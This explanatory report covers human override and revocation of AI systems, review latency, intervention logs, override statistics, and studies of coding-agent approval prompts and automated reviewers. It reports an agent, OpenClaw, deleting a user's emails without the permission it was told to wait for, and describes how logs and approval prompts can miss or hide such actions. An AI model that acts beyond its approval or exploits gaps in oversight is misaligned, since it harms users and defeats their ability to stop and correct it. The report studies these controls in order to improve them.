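# Human override and revocation of deployed AI systems: whether they are used, and whether review comes in time

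## What are override and revocation, and how does having them differ from using them?

An override is a person's decision to reject, change or reverse an automated system's output or action. Revocation means withdrawing the system's credentials, permissions or availability, or a user's access to it. Most deployed AI systems give somebody at least one of these powers. A radiologist can correct an AI tool's draft report, and a programmer can refuse a command that a coding agent proposes to run (an agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions). Lawmakers and companies rely on these powers as a safeguard against the errors that remain after testing.

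A product can have an override or revocation power for years without anyone using it. It helps to separate capability in design, meaning an override or revocation that exists in the product or its documents, from use in operation, meaning the overrides and revocations that people carry out on the running system. Product documents are evidence of design only. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, seven researchers filled in 45 fields, some about autonomy and control, for each of 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They worked from public documents, websites and demos, and ran no experiments. Such a survey can show that a manufacturer documents a stop button, but not that the button works or that anyone has ever pressed it.

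### Forms of intervention

People intervene in six main ways, which differ in who can act and in when the action bites.

| Form | What it does | Who can usually do it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Holds an action until a person accepts or refuses it | The user, or an official who must sign off | Before the action |
| Override of one output | Rejects, changes or reverses a single result | The professional who handles the case | Before the output takes effect, or afterwards if the effect is reversible |
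| Interruption | Halts a task in progress | The user or operator who is watching | During the task; completed steps stand |
| Full stop | Shuts down the whole system and all its tasks | A manager, system operator or provider | During operation; it also prevents later outputs |
| Rollback | Replaces a released model or version with an earlier one | The provider's engineers | After the outputs that prompted it; only later outputs change |
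| Revocation | Withdraws credentials, permissions, availability or a user's access | An administrator, account owner or provider | During a task if the agent is still working, otherwise after it |

One fault may call for several of these actions from different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong result changes the report. The clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor, and a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. Changing the report helps only one patient, because the tool can repeat the mistake on the next. Suspending the tool protects later patients, but it does not help anyone already treated on the basis of a wrong reading.

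Agents complicate override because one task contains many actions, some of them irreversible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the organisation using the agent can adjust. If a prompt freezes the whole task, the organisation has a reason to cut back on oversight. The proposed remedy is software that tracks which planned steps depend on one another, so that it can hold one action for approval while continuing with unrelated ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions, however, that emergency stops and rollbacks may achieve little against agents that act faster than people can follow. Restoring an earlier version of the model also does not recover files the agent has deleted.

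### Where the person stands

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual labels for three kinds of oversight: a person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance afterwards. Approving each action gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under a heavy workload it turns into rubber-stamping. Watching keeps the system fast but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing afterwards works at large volumes but reveals harm to individuals late.

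Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a required approval and a veto differ in their causal role. A required approval is a "gate", and nothing happens without it. A veto is a "switch", and the system goes ahead unless somebody acts, even if the person overseeing it has fallen asleep.

Baum and Laux classify review as after the fact when the person cannot intervene before the output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. An office that holds the day's decisions overnight and releases them after a morning check still reviews them in time. A driver who watches a car brake in an emergency has no chance to correct it. The same driver may hold several positions at once, confirming each lane change but only being able to override the choice of route. On their account, a person who must click "approve" every time and does so without judgement is in the loop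 but is not overseeing anything.

### Human oversight and the assumptions behind it

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It defines an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. The paper concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can then still step in before the output takes effect.

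Under this definition, the operator must be *able* to intervene. Only two further terms require results. "Meaningful" oversight improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" oversight has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Gaube and colleagues' definition itself requires people to act, by monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it.

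The EDPS disputes twelve common assumptions, two of which are about the technology. One is that a system will run only in the conditions its designers expected, and the other is that it will hand control to a person when a case is unusual. Both assumptions were wrong in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky and crashed fatally.

Seven are about how people and systems work together:

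- Automation leaves human judgement unaffected.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- A person and a machine together do better.
- Operators have suitable means of overriding the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The EDPS argues that a decision isn't human just because a person supervises it. Its example is the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final custody decisions but frequently followed the score. When operators rely on recommendations this heavily, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. Explanations can also make decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, the clinicians chose the right antidepressant treatment less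 often when wrong recommendations came with simple, easily understood explanations.

The last three assumptions are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role. Most of the paper's cases illustrate a type of failure without measuring how common it is.

### Five conditions between design and use

A control prevents harm only if it exists, someone can reach it, that person has the authority to use it and does so, and it works in time. An invented case shows how each condition can fail. A benefits office runs software that recommends whether to continue or suspend each claimant's payment. An officer sees each recommendation beside a button labelled "Reject recommendation". One day the software recommends suspending payment to a claimant who has sent in all the right papers.

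An override button may have no effect on the decision. For example, a click might store a note in the file while the payment system keeps using the original recommendation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such controls "pseudo-options". Their examples are stop buttons that malfunction and workplaces that disregard the person's actions by default.

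An override button may work, but only on a screen that the officer's login does not open, or only from a desk in the office while the officer is at a hearing across town. Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who was running an agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini. Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for permission, but it began wiping the inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, Yue twice ordered it to stop, then had to run to the computer and kill the processes. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The instruction to wait had also failed to work as an approval prompt, because the agent could carry on without an answer.

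An officer may have a working override button but lack the authority to press it. A rule may reserve rejections for a supervisor, or a manager may have made clear that nobody should reject anything. Poland's employment offices had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help each would get. Advisers had the formal power to override the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

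If the officer can reject the recommendation but accepts it anyway, one likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations without checking them enough. Sterz and colleagues say this is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to focus on other work, and people become careless after a long period without bad consequences. Expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

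The officer may also see the error and choose not to override it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding if they expect to have trouble explaining why they did it. Targets can also discourage overrides. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that recovered supposed welfare overpayments from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

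A reviewer should leave a correct recommendation alone. Some overrides are mistakes, and Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who overwrite outputs to feel needed. A high override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, is therefore not good in itself. The fourth condition is that the reviewer rejects outputs when rejection is warranted. Causal power over the system is not enough for this, since Sterz and colleagues also require an effective overseer to have knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions.

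Finally, the officer may reject the recommendation after the office has sent its payment instructions to the bank. Documents can establish whether a button exists, and login rights and job rules help establish who can reach it and who may press it. Only evidence from the system in use can establish whether officers reject wrong recommendations, and how soon.

### Handling time, review latency and the intervention window

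Handling time is the time a reviewer spends on one item. Review latency runs from an output or alert until a human decision about it takes effect. The intervention window runs from an output until nobody can prevent or undo its effect any longer. A review comes in time only if the latency is shorter than the window, and handling time is just one part of the latency. In the benefits office, the week might go like this:

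| Time | Event | Handling time | Review latency | Intervention window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The software recommends suspension | | Starts | Opens |
| Wednesday 14:00 | The officer opens the case | Starts | Running | Open |
| Wednesday 14:06 | The officer clicks "Reject recommendation" | Ends: 6 minutes | Running | Open |
| Wednesday 18:00 | The daily transfer carries the rejection to the payment system | | Ends: 57 hours | Open |
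| Thursday 06:00 | The payment file goes to the bank | | | Closes: 69 hours |

The claimant gets the money with twelve hours to spare. If the officer had clicked at 18:10 on Wednesday, the rejection would have waited for Thursday's transfer, and the latency would have been 81 hours, longer than the 69-hour window. Handling would still have taken six minutes. Training the officer to read faster would not have helped, because nearly all the delay comes from the queue and the transfer.

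The length of the window also depends on which effect is being reversed. If the payment fails on Thursday, the office can send the arrears the following week, so the loss of money is reversible for much longer than 69 hours, but the recipient will still have missed Thursday's rent.

Where a monitoring system raises alerts, there is a further delay before the alert. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, add up three lags: from an agent's activity to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. In their example, an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after human review had begun.

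## What can an intervention log prove?

People can work out afterwards whether a review came in time only if someone recorded each step. An intervention log records who approved, refused, stopped or revoked what, when and why. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to keep one. Its audit guidance page, *Human review*, asks them to log each override of an AI decision and the reasons for it, as well as the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions.

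A log like this is good evidence that people made decisions. Establishing whether they checked anything first is harder and usually requires evidence from outside the log.

### The fields a useful log needs

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Output, with the evidence on screen | What did the reviewer have to judge? |
| Time shown | When could the review begin? |
| Time decided | How long did the reviewer have the case open? |
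| Reviewer | Who decided, and did that person have the authority? |
| Decision | Did the reviewer accept, change or reject the output, or not answer? |
| Reason | What did the reviewer think was right or wrong with it? |
| Whether the action was still reversible | Could the decision still change anything? |
| Later outcome | Was the output correct, and was the reviewer? |

In the invented benefits office, the two times would be 14:00 and 14:06 on Wednesday. Handling time was therefore at most six minutes, and less if the officer spent some of that time on the phone. These times don't measure the 57-hour review latency. For that, the log must also record when the software made its recommendation and when the rejection reached the payment system.

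An intervention log can easily omit whether an action was still reversible, and this is hard to reconstruct later. On an EU discussion forum, Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, imagined a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation, and asked whether the hospital could show six months later what the clinician saw, which model version was running and whether intervention was still possible. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so a system must record them then or lose them. Phiri thinks many organisations can prove an override but far fewer can prove its context, though this is an impression, not a survey result. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a design that uses reversibility to help decide who must approve an agent's action. Actions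 that are hard to reverse need a named person's approval and a written justification, and nobody can edit earlier log entries.

A log that records only "accept" or "reject" also doesn't show whether a reviewer who overrode a letter fixed its tone or reversed its conclusion. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a record that keeps the original, the changes and the result, with a flag for whether the reviewer refined the same decision or substituted another. Many substitutions suggest that the agent makes bad decisions, while many refinements suggest that it decides well but expresses its decisions badly.

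Logs of agent activity need more detail because one task contains many actions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage (whether an action appears in the log) from fidelity (whether the entry holds enough to reconstruct the action). A log might record that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data that came back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls and their parameters, results, and the plans an agent rejected. It also recommends that the organisations that run agents protect the logs and make tampering evident.

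How much a thin log loses depends on what an auditor needs to find out. *Brain API* (2026), which proposes a control system for agents, applies six audit questions to its own decision record and to a conventional log holding one proposal and one verdict. Two of the questions could be answered from the conventional log, and all six from the fuller record. The questions are the paper's own, which favours its design, but the gaps matter for human review too. For example, the conventional log did not record alternatives. An officer who accepts a suspension of benefits because the only other button is "Reject" might have chosen "Ask for more documents" if the screen had offered it.

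According to Anthropic's documentation, the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, can export a log entry for each decision on whether the agent may use a tool. The entry records the tool, the time, "accept" or "reject", and where the decision came from, such as a person or a saved rule. A separate timing record shows how long the agent waited for an answer. The log omits the text of the command unless an administrator turns it on. The documented fields for a decision also leave out what an auditor would most like to know, which is whether the decision later proved right. They don't include the user's reason or whether the action was reversible either.

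### What the override rate shows

The simplest statistic from a log is the override rate, *r*. It depends on three quantities:

*r* = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects. The term *e*·*d* is the share of all outputs that are justifiably overridden, and (1 − *e*)·*f* is the share overridden by mistake.

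Measured values of *d* and *f* are scarce, but *EduPanel* (2026) reports some. It planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to verify the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. The table applies these values and some invented ones to 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong.

| Reviewer | *d* | *f* | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate |
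|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 2% |
| Rejects 2% of cases at random | 2% | 2% | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| As in *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 88 | 980 | 10.7% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the perfect reviewer from the random one, because their rates are the same even though the random one misses 196 of the 200 errors. The experts' rate is five times as high, but about eleven of every twelve of their rejections would be mistakes because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

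The override rate does set limits if someone has measured *e* separately. If reviewers override 0.5% of outputs when 2% are wrong, they catch at most a quarter of the errors, even if every override is justified. If they override 10%, they reject at least 8% of the correct outputs. An override rate equal to the error rate is the least informative, because it is consistent with any value of *d* from zero to 100%.

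Measuring *e* requires an independent check of a fairly large random sample of outputs, including ones that reviewers accepted. If checkers find 10 errors in 500 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and nearly 4%.

### What no overrides at all can prove

A log with no overrides can be stronger evidence than one with a few. Suppose again that 2% of outputs are wrong, and that the reviewer catches 90% of errors and never rejects a correct output. The chance of an override in any one case is 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%, so the chance of none in 500 cases is

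(1 − 0.018)^500 ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01%.

If the reviewer also made some mistaken rejections, an empty log would be even less likely. By the same calculation, an empty log makes catch rates above about 30% implausible, because a reviewer with such a rate would have less than a 5% chance of reaching 500 cases without an override.

A short log with no overrides doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to review. Over 50 cases, the same 90% reviewer has a 40% chance of never needing to override anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, therefore goes too far for short logs when it claims that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing.

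The calculation assumes that the 2% error rate applies to these outputs. If the true rate is 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a 64% chance of logging no interventions in 500 cases. A supplier's test result may not establish the true rate, because the supplier may have tested on easier cases. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. Errors often cluster, for instance after a faulty software update, so 500 cases from a quiet period may contain no errors to catch.

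### Separating skill from suspicion

An override rate depends on both a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and their response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same apparent evidence of one. Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to measure the two separately in radar operators and other people who look for rare signals. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who check AI outputs. They argue that it can also cover unfair outputs, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

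*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for a checking test. In the notation used here, with *z* for the function that converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, they are:

- Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime", not to be confused with *d*) = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)
- Response bias, or criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)]

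A reviewer who rejects at random has a sensitivity of zero, because *d* and *f* are equal. One who rejects 90% of errors and 2% of correct outputs has a sensitivity of 3.3. The *EduPanel* experts score about 1.1. A higher *c* means the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting.

Two equally skilled reviewers can have very different override rates. Suppose Ana rejects 84% of errors and 16% of correct outputs, while Ben rejects 50% of errors and 2.3% of correct outputs. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of 2. If 2% of outputs are wrong, Ana overrides 17% of cases and Ben 3%. Which reviewer does better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a mistaken rejection, and no formula can determine that.

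The share of errors a reviewer rejects can be misleading on its own, because the reviewer may also be rejecting correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's criteria, and the models were always shown the review that revealed the error. The experiment varied only how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work and whether each review named its restaurant. Across the models, the share of errors rejected stayed between 99.3% and 100%. In the most affected model, however, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the assistant's account grew more detailed. On a test made up only of errors, that model would have scored almost perfectly. Two of the five models barely changed, and the experiment included no human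 reviewers, but tests of human reviewers have the same measurement problem.

Signal detection also affects what a log must record. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people accept AI advice, counting only cases where the person's initial decision differed from the AI's. An ordinary log has no initial decision because the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation first. For one dataset without initial decisions, the researchers had to infer acceptance by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record a judgement before seeing the AI's. The log then shows whether a reviewer who accepted the recommendation had already reached the same answer or changed their mind.

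### Evidence that someone is checking

The most direct way to measure *d* is a seeded test, in which the organisation places known errors among real cases. The ICO suggests a version it calls "mystery shopping", where the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check whether their input is meaningful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends also including true but surprising statements, because a test that scores only the errors caught rewards people for rejecting everything.

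Small tests give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 seeded errors scores 90%, but their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. Catching all 20 makes sensitivity infinite under the formula, so the usual correction adds half a catch to the count and one to the number of errors, giving 20.5 out of 21, or 98%. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones, because an organisation that seeds only glaring errors will overestimate its reviewers. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off the correct rating and 55% of those four points off.

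Reviewers can also notice an error without acting on it. The *EduPanel* experts often disagreed with a planted error but rarely revised their own ratings, so a log of changed ratings would have omitted most of what they noticed.

Later outcomes provide evidence of whether the officer decided real cases correctly. When an appeal overturns a suspension that the officer accepted, the log can record a missed error, and when a second reviewer reinstates a recommendation that the officer rejected, it can record a mistaken override. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the researchers knew which women had cancer, so they could tell that second readers corrected a wrong first opinion more often when it came from AI than when it came from a person, but also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. A count of overrides would have combined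 these corrections and mistakes.

Most organisations learn the outcomes of only some cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may fail to object because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. In the benefits office, a claimant who wrongly keeps a payment has no reason to appeal, unlike one who wrongly loses it. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that there were few errors.

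Comparing reviewers helps if the office assigns cases at random. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, careful officers who each review 1,000 cases should mostly make between 11 and 29 overrides. If one makes 3 and another makes 60, they can't both be reviewing well, but the log can't show whether the first, the second or both are at fault. A second review of a sample of each officer's cases would help settle it.

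Handling time is better evidence of bad review than of good review. An officer who accepts a ten-page file in four seconds has not read it, but one who takes four minutes may have spent them on something else. Claude Code's timing record has this weakness because it measures how long the agent waited, not how long the user spent reading.

A change in the override rate is hard to interpret without the error rate. If errors halve after an update, overrides by an equally careful reviewer should fall too. If errors stay constant while overrides fall towards zero, reviewers have probably stopped looking or have learned that overriding gets them into trouble. Changes in the logging software can also create a false trend. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some failed permission requests as user rejections, but it now attributes them to its configuration. The number of logged user rejections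 would therefore drop after the update even if users behaved the same way.

### What logs miss

If an agent acts without asking, as the one in Summer Yue's inbox did, nobody has the chance to refuse, so a log of human decisions may contain no refusal to count. Some products also let users turn approval off. Claude Code can log a switch into its "bypassPermissions" mode, so an auditor can see when prompts stopped, provided the organisation collects that event as well as individual decisions.

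Blanket permissions make human approvals harder to count. Suppose a programmer approves a command once, chooses "don't ask again", and the agent then runs it 99 more times. In an interactive session, Claude Code logs one decision by the user and 99 under "config", a label that also covers company policy and tools that are safe by nature. In sessions run through its developer kit, all 100 entries carry the label for a permanent approval by the user. An analyst who treated each of those entries as a separate decision would count 100 human approvals, although the user approved the command only once.

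Rejections are similarly ambiguous. Claude Code treats a prompt that the user dismisses without answering as a rejection, although it labels the source separately. The user may have disagreed with the action or wanted to type a new instruction.

Informal workarounds leave log entries that look like agreement. An officer who thinks a suspension is wrong might change the claimant's recorded income until the software recommends payment, then accept the recommendation. The log shows an acceptance and no override, though the officer has in effect reversed the system's decision. Another officer might phone a colleague in the payments team and ask them to hold the file, so the claimant is still paid while the log shows an accepted suspension.

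Incentives can raise or lower the number of overrides logged. The EDPS found that some managers in Poland's employment offices discouraged or prohibited overrides, so a low count there would have been poor evidence that advisers agreed with the algorithm. A manager who reads that zero overrides is suspicious might instead set a target of 2%. Officers could meet it by overriding two cases in every hundred at random, and the log would then show the override rate expected of a perfect reviewer.

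### Stop controls that nobody has needed

A control that shuts an AI system down completely may go unused for years because nothing has gone wrong. Its log will then be empty whether or not the control still works, so the only way to find out is to run drills that use it.

Reliability engineers face the same problem with fire pumps and emergency valves, whose faults stay hidden until someone needs them. They use a simple approximation for the probability of failure on demand:

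probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a hidden fault can begin at any point between tests, so on average it lasts half the interval before a test reveals it. Suppose a stop control develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, a rate of 0.1 a year. With one test a year, the chance that it fails when needed is about 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5%. With monthly tests, it is about 0.4%. If nobody tests it for ten years, the approximation no longer holds, and the chance that it has failed by the end is 63%.

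The approximation assumes a constant failure rate, tests that find every fault, immediate repair, and an emergency that is equally likely at any time. A constant failure rate is a poor fit for software, which tends to break when someone changes it. A stop control that passed its last test may fail after an update renames a service or moves the agent's work to another server. It therefore makes sense to test after every significant change as well as on a schedule.

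A small number of successful drills is also weak evidence that a control is reliable. If the control has worked in all 20 drills, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing directly that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 drills without a failure.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends logging each drill and how long it takes to halt the system, then comparing that time with how soon harm would become irreversible. Sending a test command from a desk to an idle server checks only part of the control. A fuller drill starts with an alert to whoever is on duty, at night if the agent runs at night, and ends when someone confirms that the agent's tasks have stopped. Yue's attempts to stop an agent by phone failed, and a drill from the phone could have revealed the problem before the agent reached the inbox. The log should mark drills as drills,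 or a later reader may count them as real interventions.

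## How do people use approval prompts and interruptions with coding agents?

Coding agents produce unusually large records of human intervention, because a programmer may answer dozens of approval prompts a day and the vendor can count the answers. In 2026 several vendors began handing approvals to automated reviewers, which are separate AI models that allow or block an action in the user's place.

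### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

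Interruptions also rose with experience. Anthropic measured them per turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is halted by the user. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic attributes the increase to experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong, whereas newcomers who approve every step rarely need to interrupt.

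The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns leave little time to step in. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes, so users probably discover many mistakes in long turns only afterwards.

Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The five most common were:

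| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user's requirements had changed | 5% |

Most of these interruptions look like ordinary steering. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five categories is specific to danger.

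The study has several weaknesses. It covers only one company's models, and the Claude Code data come overwhelmingly from software work, where people can test results and often undo them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking Claude's classifications against the underlying sessions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. The experience curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 had averaged about five a day. These users may have differed from the others from the start.

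*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on Anthropic's figures, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These figures are close to Anthropic's. However, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, while *SWE-chat* found questions in only about 3% of turns.

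They also counted pushback, where the user's next message corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. Pushback followed about 46% of prompts, ten times the rate of interruptions. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss most of the disagreement between users and agents. But pushback comes after the agent's turn, so users can use it to correct code but not to prevent a command from running.

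### Users approve nearly every prompt

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of approval prompts for individual actions. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A 3% rejection rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous commands users catch. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even careful users would reject few of them.

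When Claude Code presents a plan for a task, however, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject one just to change a detail, so attention does not explain the whole gap between 39% and 3%. Still, the 39% rate is evidence that users don't accept whatever the agent proposes.

The 97% also excludes every action for which users have removed the prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that starts with python". Such a rule is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode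 that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle approval prompts. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

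However, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Approving 97% of prompts would be harmless if people approved the routine ones and rejected the few dangerous ones. Testing whether they do requires showing them a dangerous command.

### A test with one dangerous command

Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment set up for the test. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. This was a seeded test, as defined earlier, with one known error per person.

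The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that it allowed. Both therefore caught 143 − 6 = 137, and the rest of the table follows:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
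| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both to approve would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person would have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points and brought back every prompt.

People were also least likely to refuse the commands that the automated reviewer wrongly allowed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) it allowed. If people and the reviewer had made mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently hard for both to judge.

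Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

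The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers catch in their own work. The testers had no files of their own to lose and could reasonably expect a paid study to be harmless. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more closely. The comparison also covers ordinary clicking rather than careful review. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

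Testing only dangerous commands also doesn't measure how often either reviewer would block safe ones. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%, so it is unlikely to have reached 89% by blocking commands indiscriminately. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

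People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions described in plain language. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the seven.

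Several differences could explain the gap from 13.6%. Yan's sessions were short, the consequences were easy to understand, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had reason to stay alert. The definition of an error also differs. Most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, but only about a fifth approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

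### How an automated reviewer replaces the prompt

Claude Code's automated reviewer works in a feature called auto mode. An action passes through up to five steps:

1. **Rules.** Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, as well as edits inside the project folder. The user's own narrow permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones.
2. **A quick check.** A separate model looks at any other action and decides at once whether to flag it. Anthropic tuned this step to lean towards blocking, and it flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions in the employee test.
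3. **A slower check.** If the quick check flags the action, the model reasons about it before deciding. This cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%.
4. **Refusal.** The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user.
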